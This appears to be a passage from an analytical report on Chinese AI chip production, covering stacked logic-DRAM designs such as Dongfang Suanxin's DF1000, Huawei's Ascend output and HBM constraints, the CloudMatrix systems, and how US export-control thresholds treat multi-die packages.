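Wei claimed 120 trillion operations per second at about 60 W, or 2 trillion per watt, and said this beat Nvidia's A100. TrendForce's *China Claims New Architecture Using 14nm Logic and 18nm DRAM* (2025) pointed out that the A100 reaches 312 trillion. Wei could have meant efficiency, since the A100 draws up to 400 W and therefore delivers about 0.8 trillion operations per second per watt.

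The efficiency claim is hard to judge because Wei did not say how many bits the numbers in each operation had. Tom's Hardware compared it with 8.33 trillion operations per watt for Nvidia's B200, but that figure is for 4-bit arithmetic. At 16 bits the B200 is about four times slower, or 2.1 trillion operations per watt. Wei's design would be about as efficient as the B200 if he meant 16-bit operations, but only a quarter as efficient if he meant 4-bit operations.

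At 16 bits, Wei's figure of 2 trillion operations per watt would be almost five times the V100's efficiency on a similar process. Shorter memory links could provide only a small part of that gain. Assuming HBM uses about 4 picojoules per bit, the V100's memory traffic of 0.9 terabytes per second takes about 29 W, a tenth of the chip's power. Lowering the voltage would save much more. For example, going from 1 V to 0.6 V cuts the energy per operation to 36%. Together with a better design, this might bring a 14 nm chip fairly close to Wei's figure, but its circuits would run more slowly, so it would need more silicon to match the same overall speed.

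Wei also claimed that a computing centre performing 10²¹ operations per second would use 85% less energy than one with "traditional architectures" and cost 57% as much. At 2 trillion operations per watt, the chips in such a centre would draw 500 megawatts. About a million H100s could do the same work at 16 bits using 710 megawatts, so the saving over H100s would be around 30%. Wei's 85% must refer to a much less efficient system, which he did not identify. The centre would need more than eight million of Wei's chips, each of which performs 120 trillion operations per second.

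### Earlier Chinese chips

Chinese companies had been bonding logic to memory for several years before the speech. *184QPS/W 64Mb/mm2 3D Logic-to-DRAM Hybrid Bonding* (Niu, Li and colleagues, 2022) presented a chip that Alibaba and the Xi'an memory company UniIC developed for recommendation systems. These systems look up many small entries scattered across huge tables and do little arithmetic on each, so memory speed matters more to them than to almost any other AI task.

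Or-Bach, who runs the chip technology company MonolithIC 3D, wrote that the paper claimed to improve AI computing more than a thousandfold. His company published a blog post about it titled "China May Win in AI Computing". But a gain on recommendation lookups does not carry over to training a large model, because training performs far more operations on each byte it reads.

Capacity is also limited. At the density given in the paper's title, 64 megabits (8 megabytes) per square millimetre, one layer of memory covering an 800 mm² processor die would hold 6.4 gigabytes, compared with the H100's 80 gigabytes. Denser memory and more layers would help, but stacked memory can't extend beyond the footprint of the logic.

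Or-Bach saw no sign in English-language electronics media that anyone had adopted the technology until he came across advertisements for a teardown of a Jasminer device by the analysis firm TechInsights. The Jasminer X4 was a Chinese chip for mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Each mining attempt read about 8 kilobytes from random places in a table of several gigabytes, so a miner's speed depended almost entirely on memory bandwidth. The maker advertised a server that made 520 million attempts per second at 240 W, which implies more than 4 terabytes per second of useful memory reads. Ethereum ended mining in September 2022, and most of the market disappeared. The X4 is good evidence that Chinese companies could sell bonded logic and memory commercially, but mining involves none of the dense matrix arithmetic that makes an AI chip hard to build on an old process.

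The Chinese Academy of Sciences' "Big Chip" project built a processor from 16 chiplets made at 22 nm, each with 16 cores, and laid out a design that could grow to 100 chiplets and 1,600 cores. The cores are general-purpose and do much less matrix arithmetic per square millimetre than an AI accelerator, so the project is more useful as a test of connecting many dies than as a way to match an H100.

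### Dongfang Suanxin's DF1000

When Wei gave his speech, Tom's Hardware called the design "strictly hypothetical" and saw no evidence that China could build it. A chip of this kind has since reached a customer. Wei is the founder, chairman and chief executive of Dongfang Suanxin, a Shanghai company set up in May 2024, which launched its DF1000 accelerator in July 2026. TrendForce's *China’s Dongfang Suanxin Unveils HBM-Free 14nm AI Chip* (2026) gives the company's specifications, shown here beside two Nvidia chips:

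| | DF1000 | H100 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 520 trillion | 989 trillion | 989 trillion |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 6.4 | 3.35 | 4.8 |
| Operations per byte to keep the arithmetic units busy | 81 | 295 | 206 |

The DF1000 has 53% of the H100's speed and 1.9 times its memory bandwidth. The DF1000's TPP of 8,320 is slightly higher than that of Huawei's Ascend 950, which SMIC makes on its most advanced process.

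Which Nvidia chip the DF1000 can rival depends on the task. When a language model with 16-bit weights generates text, the chip does about one operation per user for each byte it reads from memory. With up to 81 users sharing each reading of the weights, memory bandwidth limits both chips, so the DF1000 could generate 1.9 times as many tokens as the H100. Beyond 81 users, arithmetic speed limits the DF1000, and the H100 overtakes it at about 155 users. In prefill, and in most of the work of training, the H100 would be 1.9 times as fast.

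The calculation assumes that the model fits in memory and that software uses both chips equally well. According to ServerNews' *В Китае представлен ИИ-ускоритель DF1000 с памятью 3D DRAM* (2026), Dongfang Suanxin claims 500 tokens per second on Llama 3 70B, which has 70 billion weights. At 8 bits per weight, one DF1000 could read the whole model only 91 times per second. The claim must therefore refer to several users, several chips or a shortcut such as using fewer bits per weight combined with guessing several tokens at once.

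The first cluster has 128 accelerator cards, which on paper equal about 67 H100s. 网易's *7天适配大模型、年底千卡级集群交付* (2026) reports that an unnamed customer is using it for training and that the cluster ran for 72 hours without interruption. The company says it adapted mainstream models, including one with 130 billion weights, to the chip in seven days. It also says it will deliver a cluster of about a thousand cards, or some 530 H100-equivalents, by the end of the year.

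Three days is a short test for a training cluster. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so at 40% of peak speed, 128 cards could train a 130-billion-weight model on about 9 billion tokens in 72 hours. Developers of large models now use trillions. The test shows that the hardware and software work together at a small scale. The company itself reported all the results.

### What the specifications leave out

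ServerNews does not report the DF1000's silicon area, power or memory capacity. These figures would show how much the design has gained over older 14 nm chips.

Logic with the V100's transistor density and clock speed and the H100's design efficiency would need roughly 1,950 mm², more than two full-size dies, to perform 520 trillion operations per second. The DF1000 may need less, since placing memory on top of the die removes some of the interface circuits along its edges and leaves more room for arithmetic. It may also contain several stacks. Mujtaba (2026), in *China Develops Its First 3.5D "Infinity Chiplet" & 3D DRAM Tech*, reports that the company also presented a "3.5D" packaging technology, the industry's term for placing vertical stacks side by side.

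The DF1000 would draw about 1,250 W at the V100's efficiency, or 260 W at Wei's 2 trillion operations per watt. The accelerator card follows an industry standard called OAM, according to 快科技's *全球首款！国产3D AI芯片发布* (2026). AMD's MI350X uses the same type of module and draws up to 1,000 W, so the format can accommodate an inefficient chip. Dongfang Suanxin offers its eight-card server with air or liquid cooling, but its 64-card system only with liquid cooling.

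Heat could limit the design more than total power does. If the cooler sits on top of the stack, heat from the DF1000's logic has to pass through several layers of memory. DRAM stores each bit as a small electric charge that leaks faster as the temperature rises, so hot memory has to refresh its data more often, which uses more energy and bandwidth.

The company bonds whole wafers, as Huawei does for its Kirin chips, so a faulty layer can spoil the good layers bonded to it. The problem should be smaller here than with two layers of 7 nm-class logic, because memory has spare rows that can replace faulty ones and 14 nm production needs fewer of the patterning steps that cause defects.

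The DF1000's two planned successors are each supposed to double the previous chip's speed. ServerNews lists 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations and 15 terabytes per second for the DF2000, still at 14 nm, and 2,000 trillion operations and 20 terabytes per second for the DF3000. Without a better process, each doubling needs about twice as much logic unless the design or clock speed improves. TrendForce expects the DF2000 in the last quarter of 2026 and the DF3000 in late 2027, while ServerNews puts them around the start of 2027 and in 2028. In China Daily's *New AI chip to boost computing hardware* (2026), Wei said only that the next generation would tape out, meaning the finished design would go to the factory, by the end of 2026. Volume production usually follows many months after tape-out, so any launch in 2026 would come well before large deliveries.

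### Capacity at 14 nm and at 28 nm

China's large share of the world's "mature" chip production does not measure its capacity to build chips like the DF1000. Rhodium Group's *Thin Ice* follows the US definition of legacy chips, which covers 28 nm and older and so excludes 14 nm. China made about 31% of the world's legacy chips at the end of 2023, up from 17% in 2015. Rhodium Group cites a 2024 projection, which reflected factories already planned, that China will have 39% of world capacity by 2027. China accounted for 55% of the planned expansion, or about 4 million 200-millimetre-equivalent wafers a month.

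Most of these lines can't make 14 nm logic, because they produce planar transistors and moving to fin-shaped ones takes different process steps and better machines. Many make power chips, analogue chips and microcontrollers for cars and appliances. They could supply large numbers of interposers and power-delivery parts for AI packages, and the more advanced lines could make chiplets like those of the Big Chip project.

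Capacity at 14 nm is much smaller and harder to measure. SMIC, the main Chinese producer, does not publish a separate figure. It originally planned for its first fin-transistor plant, in Shanghai, to make 35,000 wafers a month at 14 nm and below combined, each 300 millimetres across. In area, that equals about 79,000 wafers of 200 millimetres, or 2% of the planned expansion at 28 nm and above. SMIC has since added capacity, but it has also used much of it for 7 nm-class chips.

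SMIC's 14 nm and 7 nm processes use many of the same machines, so 14 nm accelerators could compete with Huawei's chips for production capacity. A 14 nm wafer needs fewer passes through those machines, so it would displace less than one 7 nm wafer. But it also provides much less computing power, and whether making 14 nm wafers instead is worthwhile depends on yields that SMIC keeps secret.

US export controls cover the production of logic at 14 nm and below and DRAM at 18 nm and below, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China using “chip stacking” to reach performance of embargoed Nvidia GPUs*. Wei's two processes are exactly at those limits, so the controls cover both. Chinese factories at this level still depend heavily on imported machines, although Wei describes the supply chain as fully home-grown. The design does avoid EUV lithography and HBM, the two things China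 finds hardest to obtain.

### Should China build on mature nodes?

Ye Tianchun, another leading figure in the China Semiconductor Industry Association, has urged companies to stop following TSMC from one node to the next. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip industry leader asks companies to focus on building innovations*, he wants them to concentrate on mature nodes, new architectures and packaging, and he wants chip designers and packaging companies to work together. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has similarly argued that China can reach leading performance by "stacking and clustering" chips.

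The case for older chips is partly commercial, because cars, appliances and industrial machines need large numbers of them and China can sell them without waiting for EUV machines. The case is weaker for AI, because buyers compare accelerators with Nvidia's latest. In AI packages, older nodes make most sense for supporting dies and for tasks limited by memory, where a slower processor with fast memory can outperform a faster processor with slower memory.

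Wei also has a political reason, which is that he thinks China should abandon the American technological route because models, chips and software have all become dependent on Nvidia and its CUDA programming platform. But using an unfamiliar architecture doesn't remove that dependence. Developers still have to move their programs to it, and Dongfang Suanxin's 550 employees have to maintain a compiler, libraries and training software as well as design chips. The company's seven-day figure for adapting models is encouraging, but it covers only models the company picked.

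Foreign competitors can also bond memory to logic, and their logic chips are better. The American start-up d-Matrix is testing stacked DRAM on a chip called Pavehawk and plans to use it in an inference accelerator called Raptor, according to Notebookcheck. If Nvidia adopted the same method, the DF1000 would lose its advantage in bandwidth and would still be slower at arithmetic.

Wei accepts part of the critics' case. At the DF1000's launch, he said that stacking several layers of silicon often lowers yields. He also said that limited access to advanced nodes remains the Chinese industry's fundamental constraint and caps its performance.

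## How much computing power do these packages add up to, and what holds it down?

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, with a combined computing power of about 880,000 H100-equivalents. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a unit used to add up chips of different speeds. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips that year, with a combined 23 million H100-equivalents. All four figures are medians.

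Huawei's total is just under 4% of Nvidia's, and it reaches only 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges. Nvidia makes about four times as many chips, and its average chip is six to seven times as powerful (3.9 H100-equivalents versus 0.59).

### Four supplies of memory

The model starts from memory. For each supply that Huawei can draw on, Epoch AI estimates how many chips it could equip. Multiplying by each chip's total processing performance (TPP) relative to the H100's gives the computing power:

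| Chip and memory supply | Chips | H100-equivalents per chip | H100-equivalents in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR, memory probably not HBM | 750,000 | 0.51 | 380,000 |
| 910C, foreign HBM acquired by the end of 2025 | 430,000 | 0.81 | 350,000 |
| 950DT, Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 0.51 | 120,000 |
| 950DT, HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 0.51 | 40,000 |

The last column adds up to 890,000, close to the published median. The Wall Street Journal also reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips. But half of Epoch AI's total comes directly from a separate press report on the 950PR, so the agreement is weaker support than it looks.

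Only 240,000 of the chips use HBM made in China, and the largest group relies on slower memory. Even so, Huawei does somewhat better on memory bandwidth. The 1.5 million chips have about as much as 1.15 million H100s, or roughly 5% of Nvidia's total.

The 910C figure depends on how much foreign memory Huawei has left. Chinese firms bought about 13 million HBM stacks before US controls on HBM took effect. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of them, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei, and that Huawei used about 7.6 million by the end of 2025, including those lost in failed packages. With eight stacks per chip and 80% of packages surviving assembly, the remaining 2.8 million would supply 280,000 chips. Smuggled memory used in 2025 production would have left enough of the stockpile for another 150,000 chips. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

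The smuggling estimate is the weakest part. Epoch AI inferred it from unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory, assuming a price of $15 per gigabyte, and calls it highly speculative. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) described one possible route. A supplier mounts HBM beside a cheap 16 nm die and ships the two as a finished package, which the rules allowed. The buyer then melts the solder and recovers the memory.

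Assumptions about timing matter even more. Epoch AI treats forecasts of Chinese HBM capacity as the rate reached at the end of each year, and allows five months from starting a memory wafer to finishing an AI chip. Without these two assumptions, Huawei could make about 960,000 chips with Chinese HBM in 2026 instead of 240,000, and its total would rise to about 1.25 million H100-equivalents, or 5% of Nvidia's. If the foreign stock had already run out, the total would fall to about 540,000, a little over 2% of Nvidia's.

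The estimate for the 950DT may be too high. The first cluster built on it began operating only in mid-November, which leaves little time for 320,000 chips to reach customers this year. But many chips could have been made and not yet installed.

### Why memory runs out before processor dies

Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have capacity for nearly 50,000 advanced wafers a month in 2025. About 140 dies of 400 mm² fit on a wafer. If 30% of them work and 80% of packages survive assembly, the 1.07 million Ascend 950s in the table need about 5,000 wafers a month, or about a tenth of that capacity. That leaves a large margin, even though SMIC also uses this capacity for phone chips and other customers, and not all of it can run the N+3 process.

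A memory maker can't simply turn ordinary DRAM lines over to HBM, because most of the difficulty lies in the later steps:

1. **Make the memory wafers.** The manufacturer prints the memory cells and adds through-silicon vias, as in an interposer.
2. **Thin them.** It grinds each wafer down to about 50 micrometres, roughly half the thickness of a sheet of paper.
3. **Cut and test.** It separates the dies and discards the faulty ones.
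4. **Stack them.** It places eight or twelve memory dies on a base die and joins them with tiny solder bumps. The vias carry signals up and down the stack.
5. **Test the stack.** A bad joint near the bottom can make all the dies above it useless.

Taller memory stacks are more likely to fail because each added die is another chance for a stacking error. Suppose that a quarter of a manufacturer's eight-die stacks work and that all the failures come from stacking. Each die then has about an 84% chance of being attached successfully, because 0.84 to the eighth power is about 0.25. At the same success rate, only about one in eight twelve-die stacks would work. This may explain why Epoch AI expects this year's 950DTs to have 96 gigabytes of memory instead of the 144 that Huawei announced. Both versions have four stacks, but the 96-gigabyte version needs only eight dies in each.

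### What CXMT and XMC can supply

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) is China's largest DRAM maker, with 10% of world DRAM revenue. SemiAnalysis, as cited by Epoch AI, expects CXMT's HBM capacity to grow from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75% of the output this year and 65% in 2028, as Cambricon, Alibaba and other Chinese chip designers compete for it. It also assumes that XMC, a smaller maker, produces a tenth as much as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei.

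The best recent evidence on yields is Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (28 October 2026). Two people familiar with the matter said only 20% to 30% of CXMT's HBM3E met specifications, compared with about 70% at South Korea's SK Hynix, the market leader. HBM3E is the generation before the newest, HBM4. CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers and expected limited production within two months. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* had already reported that CXMT was making small quantities.

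This does not require a large cut to Epoch AI's estimate, because the estimate already seems to allow for poor yields. With the five-month delay, CXMT's HBM for chips finished in 2026 comes from roughly 100,000 wafers. Huawei's share, plus XMC's output, would be about 85,000 wafers. Allowing for packaging losses, the 240,000 chips need 9.6 million good memory dies, or about 113 per wafer. If a wafer holds around 500 such dies, the implied yield is 23%.

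CXMT's memory may also be too slow. One of Reuters' sources said that in testing, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3. To reach 4 terabytes per second with four stacks, the 950DT needs 1 terabyte per second from each, while the H100's HBM3 stacks deliver about 0.67 terabytes per second each. If CXMT's memory falls short, Huawei could still sell the chips at a lower specification, as it did with the first 950PR card.

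The shortage already affects prices and sales. Reuters reported that Huawei, Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX had raised AI chip prices by 20% to 50%, and that HBM from unofficial channels can cost several times the normal price. Cambricon's latest sales also missed expectations as chip supply tightened, according to *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026).

Investors are more optimistic. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand* quotes a fund manager as saying the market expects that monthly capacity for the Ascend 950 and 960 could rise from tens of thousands of chips to more than 100,000. At 100,000 Ascend 960s a month, Huawei would make about 1.2 million H100-equivalents a year, more than Epoch AI thinks Chinese HBM can support in 2028. The fund manager did not say where the HBM would come from.

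### From a memory gap to a performance gap

To see how far Huawei could get without foreign memory, Epoch AI also compares Nvidia with a Huawei that uses only Chinese HBM. This leaves out the 950PR as well as the stockpile and smuggling, so the gap is much wider than the 25-fold difference in actual output. The table shows Nvidia's advantage:

| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73× | 11× |
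| Computing power per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7× | 9× |
| **Total computing power** | **about 200×** | **about 100×** |
| Memory bandwidth per gigabyte of HBM | 0.96× | 2.9× |
| **Total memory bandwidth** | **71×** | **32×** |

The third row is the product of the first two. Chinese memory makers add capacity and improve their yields, so the gap in usable HBM shrinks to less than a sixth of its 2026 size. But Nvidia gets much more computing power from each gigabyte, so the gap in total computing power only halves. By 2028, Huawei would make about 1 million H100-equivalents a year with Chinese HBM, and Nvidia nearly 100 million.

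The second row reflects design choices as well as technology. Early reports put the memory of Nvidia's Rubin Ultra, its main chip for 2028, at about 1,000 gigabytes. Epoch AI now assumes 256, because HBM is scarce for Nvidia too. Spreading the same memory over four times as many processors gives far more total computing power. Huawei, by contrast, is adding memory to each chip. The Ascend 960 doubles the 950's computing power, but its 288 gigabytes of memory are three times what this year's 950DTs are likely to have.

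Huawei could also pair less memory with each processor. It would then need more processor dies to use the same amount of memory, and SMIC's output could become the limit. The 2028 forecast therefore depends on two product decisions that neither company has finalized.

More HBM would raise Huawei's output but still leave it far below Nvidia's. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese makers supplied, it could make about 11 million H100-equivalents, or 11% of Nvidia's expected output that year. Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale, worth more than $40 billion, implausible. In Epoch's optimistic scenario for 2030, China starts 2 million DRAM wafers a month and uses 30% of them for HBM. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, or 12–18% of Nvidia's expected output in 2028.

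### 384 chips against 72

Huawei's other response is to connect more chips. It says it aims to meet China's demand for computing power with large systems built using the manufacturing processes available there. Its CloudMatrix 384, introduced in 2025, links 384 Ascend 910C packages so closely that software can treat them almost as one computer. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 does the same with 72 Blackwell packages.

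| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racks | 16 | 1 | 16 |
| 16-bit operations per second | 300 quadrillion | 180 quadrillion | 1.7 |
| HBM stacks | 3,072 | 576 | 5.3 |
| Link speed per package, each way | 0.4 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s | 0.4 |
| Power | 559 kW | 145 kW | 3.9 |

The power figures come from the Tom's Hardware article *Huawei's brute force AI tactic seems to be working*. Patel and colleagues put the ratio slightly higher, at 4.1. They also say the CloudMatrix has 3.6 times the memory capacity and 2.1 times the memory bandwidth.

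Nvidia connects the chips in its rack with copper cables, which work at these speeds only over about a metre. Huawei's system is too large for copper cables alone, so it needs 6,912 optical transceivers, which convert electrical signals to light and back. These transceivers use power and sometimes fail. Nvidia announced a 256-chip optical system in 2022 but dropped it because of its cost, power use and unreliability, according to Patel and colleagues.

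For the same computing power, the CloudMatrix uses about 2.3 times as much electricity. At 8 US cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra electricity costs roughly $220,000 a year for the whole system, or less than $600 per package. That is small compared with the price of the chips, and Patel and colleagues argue that China has no shortage of power. They say it has added as much generating capacity since 2011 as the entire US grid has.

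Estimates of the total cost are rougher. The Next Platform's *The Separate But Equal AI Realms Of China And The US* guessed in 2025 that the two systems might cost about the same once everything was included. Epoch AI's comparison of newer chips is less favourable to Huawei. If a 950DT costs $20,000 and an Nvidia B300 costs $40,000, the B300 provides 3.4 times as much 4-bit computing power per dollar, but the same memory bandwidth per dollar.

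As the HBM row shows, the main drawback of this approach is that Huawei uses 5.3 times as many memory stacks as Nvidia to get 1.7 times the computing power. Linking chips lets one customer run a larger model or finish a job sooner, but it doesn't increase the number of chips Huawei can make.

### What the CloudMatrix has achieved

Zuo and colleagues measured how fast the system runs DeepSeek's R1, a model with 671 billion weights. With prompts of about 4,000 tokens, each package processed 6,688 prompt tokens per second. It generated answers at 1,943 tokens per second while keeping the wait for each user's next token below 50 milliseconds, which is enough for nearly 100 users per package. With a limit of 15 milliseconds, the rate fell to 538 tokens per second, enough for about eight users.

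They also divided these speeds by each chip's peak computing power and found that the Ascend did better than published results for Nvidia's H100 and H800. This measure partly explains the Ascend's lead in generating answers, because memory usually limits that stage and the 910C has about a quarter more memory bandwidth per unit of 8-bit computing power than the H100. Its lead in processing prompts is harder to attribute to the measure, and suggests that Huawei's software can use the hardware well when engineers tune it for one model. But the tests come from Huawei and its partner SiliconFlow and date from June 2025.

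Software for Nvidia's chips has also improved. Epoch AI cites SemiAnalysis tests in which switching serving programs raised the output of the same GB300 system from 1,920 to 9,228 tokens per second per chip.

Huawei said in September 2026 that customers had deployed more than 1,000 of these systems, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). If each has all 384 chips, together they contain at least 384,000, which is plausible given Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei made about 610,000 910Cs by the end of 2025.

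### Systems with thousands of chips

The successor, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, can link up to 8,192 Ascend 950 chips. On paper, a full system equals about 4,100 H100s. Huawei showed a smaller, 1,024-chip version at a Shanghai conference in July (陶, 2026, *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号*). The smaller version performs about 1 quintillion (10¹⁸) 8-bit operations per second. Huawei said in September that Ascend 950 systems had entered commercial use.

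Size alone is a poor guide to how well such a system works. In the CloudMatrix 384 and in Nvidia's rack, every chip can send data at full speed at the same time. Huawei can't build a network like that for 8,192 chips. It links 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group and eight groups in the full system, so data travelling between distant chips passes through shared connections that may be congested. The advertised 1 terabyte per second each way is the speed of a chip's own connection to the network, and data may reach a distant chip more slowly.

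Software can reduce the problem by keeping most communication between neighbouring chips. Spreading a model's experts over many chips, as Huawei did with R1, suits large systems fairly well, but training one large model across thousands of chips is more demanding. Huawei has not published the figures needed to judge how well its system would handle this, such as how much data can pass between two halves of the system at once.

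Failures also become more frequent as systems grow. Meta's training run for Llama 3.1, on about 16,000 Nvidia chips, stopped 419 times in 54 days, or nearly eight times a day. At the same rate per chip, a job using a full SuperPoD would stop about four times a day.

Huawei has announced a system of 4,096 Ascend 960 chips with optical components placed close to the processors. According to TechNode, 5,500 of these components replace 40,000 ordinary optical modules and save more than 550 kilowatts. Huawei says the system will be available 99.8% of the time, which would mean less than 18 hours of downtime a year. The chip is not due until 2027, so nobody outside Huawei can check the company's figures yet.

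### Are weaker chips enough?

Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) argued in *Whack-a-Chip* that better software had already undermined controls based on chip performance. Their main example was Hunyuan-Large, a language model that the Chinese company Tencent released in November 2024. According to the model's documentation, Tencent trained it on Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to stay below the US limits. The model still matched or beat the leading openly available models on several benchmarks.

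Tencent saved computing power and memory by building the model from expert networks and doing much of its arithmetic in 16 bits instead of 32. It also divided the model and its training data structures among many chips, and let the chips exchange data without going through the servers' main processors.

Gupta and colleagues put the H20 at three-quarters of the H100's performance, but its rated 16-bit speed of 148 trillion operations per second is only about 15% of the H100's. The low speed makes Tencent's result more impressive, but it also means that Tencent needed nearly seven times as many chips as it would have with H100s, or a much longer training run.

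Hunyuan-Large is weaker evidence about Huawei's chips because the H20 runs Nvidia's mature software and has fast memory that Chinese makers still struggle to match. Gupta and colleagues also found that Tencent had used A100s and H100s for other models. Chinese companies that stockpile restricted parts, or pay several times the normal price for them, evidently don't think software makes up for the difference.

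The argument that total computing power matters is that software improvements spread. American companies also use mixture-of-experts models and low-precision number formats, and they can apply them to far more chips. Epoch AI similarly argues that methods needing less memory bandwidth would ease Nvidia's shortage as well as Huawei's. Companies also need chips for experiments and for serving customers, not just for the final training run.

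Better software steadily lowers the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI ability, so export controls can delay a Chinese company from reaching that level but probably can't prevent it. Huawei's 2026 output could in principle fill eight clusters of 100,000 H100-equivalents each, enough for several large training projects, while Nvidia's could fill 230. That larger supply remains a major advantage for building the best model or serving the most users.

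### Serving and training on Ascend in 2026

Chinese developers now have good options for running models such as DeepSeek's V4 and MiniMax's M4 on Huawei's chips. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that the open-source project vLLM Ascend lists support for DeepSeek's V4-Pro on several systems. The project adapts a widely used serving program to Huawei's chips. An analyst quoted in the article says Huawei's and Cambricon's chips can already handle many of the tasks for which Chinese companies had wanted Nvidia's H200.

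There is less evidence about training. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and went back to Nvidia. 陶 reports Huawei's claim that the CloudMatrix 384 can train leading models. According to a report by the Chinese brokerage Orient Securities, cited by Yicai Global, leading developers plan to adopt Huawei's and Alibaba's chips faster after the new US limits on remote access, but training advanced models remains a major challenge.

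Part of the difficulty is CANN, Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA software. Programs written for Nvidia's chips did not suit earlier Ascends, which required developers to organise the work differently. The Ascend 950 includes hardware for CUDA's style of programming. Huawei has also opened CANN's source code, and 陶 reports that more than 3,500 developers a month contribute to or use the project's community.

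Huawei Cloud began selling access to Ascend 950 clusters outside China on 30 November, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). Foreign developers can now run their own models on the chips and compare the results with those from Nvidia's chips.

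## How do US performance limits count a package with several dies?

US export rules generally treat a package of several dies as one chip. An exporter adds up the computing power of all the dies, divides the total by the area of some of them, and compares both the total and the result of the division with limits that BIS set in October 2023. These limits determine what Nvidia and AMD may sell in China and what foundries and packaging companies outside China may make for Chinese customers, but they don't stop Huawei from selling its own packages in China.

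### Why BIS stopped limiting link speed

The October 2022 limit covered a chip only if it had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips. Training a large model takes thousands of connected chips, so slow links should have made a chip much less useful for training. Nvidia cut the links of the A800 and H800, its chips for the Chinese market, to 400 gigabytes per second but kept their speed at AI arithmetic. Engineers can make up for much of this cut by sending less data between chips and by sending it while the chips are calculating. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

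The Bureau of Industry and Security concluded in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that some chips below the 2022 limits were "nearly comparable" to controlled ones for training AI models. It removed the link-speed condition, although it wrote in a reply to public comments in the same document that it had kept the condition. A link-speed figure of 150 gigabytes per second remains only in entry 3A991, which carries much lighter controls.

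If the rule had limited only TPP, buyers could also have avoided it by using more, smaller chips to get the same computing power. CSET thinks officials wanted to lower the TPP threshold to 1,600 for this reason, but that would also have covered gaming chips and discontinued data-centre chips. BIS therefore added performance density, which is TPP divided by die area. A newer manufacturing process and a better design both raise it, so it distinguishes a small modern chip from a large old one with the same TPP.

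Suppose Nvidia cut the H100's design into four equal chips and packaged each separately. Each would have a TPP of about 3,960, below 4,800. But each would have a quarter of the area, so its density would match the H100's at about 19, more than three times the strictest density limit.

### The thresholds

The table shows how the rule treats chips for data centres that an exporter wants to send to China:

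| TPP | Performance density | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | licence |
| 1,600 to below 4,800 | 5.92 or more | licence |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | notify BIS first |
| 1,600 to below 2,400 | 3.2 to below 5.92 | notify BIS first |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | below 1.6 | none under this entry |
| 1,600 to below 2,400 | below 3.2 | none under this entry |
| below 1,600 | any | none under this entry |

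Exporters notify BIS through a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing, reporting the chip's TPP and density, the buyer, the quantity and the expected use. BIS then has 25 days to allow the sale or demand a licence application. Military buyers are not eligible. Even a chip in the last three rows may need a licence if the buyer is on the Entity List.

The Bureau of Industry and Security reprinted the same thresholds and definitions in January 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). Its summary of its November 2026 rule lists no changes to them.

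The density limits effectively set a minimum area of silicon for a given level of performance. A chip with a TPP just under 2,400 avoids the notification requirement only if it has more than 750 mm² of advanced silicon, nearly the size of an H100 die. A chip just under 4,800 needs 3,000 mm², or about three and a half of the largest dies a machine can print. Buyers can still get a lot of computing power by using many unrestricted chips, but they have to pay for far more silicon.

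However, the rule does not control chips with a low enough TPP, whatever their performance density. If Nvidia cut the H100's design into ten chips instead of four, each would have a TPP of about 1,580 and an area of 81 mm², and none would be controlled. Ten such chips would together have about the same TPP as an H100, but each would need its own package, memory and network connection. Data that moves within one die in the H100 would have to travel between packages.

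### Gaming chips

Chips not "designed or marketed" for data centres face much looser limits. They need no licence under this entry below a TPP of 4,800, whatever their density, and above it they are eligible for notification. According to CSET, BIS would judge whether a chip is designed or marketed for data centres by its features, such as a high-bandwidth connection socket, and by how the company advertises it.

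Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card has a TPP of about 5,290, so it fell into the notification category. Nvidia then introduced the RTX 4090D for China, with a TPP of about 4,710. Its 609 mm² die gives it a performance density of 7.7. A data-centre chip with the same figures would need a licence.

BIS added the distinction because gaming chips keep improving, and fixed limits would have caught more of them every year. But a buyer can put gaming cards in a server however Nvidia markets them. The cards' slower memory and lack of fast links make them less useful for training large models, and that is a better reason than marketing to treat them differently.

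### Which parts of a package count

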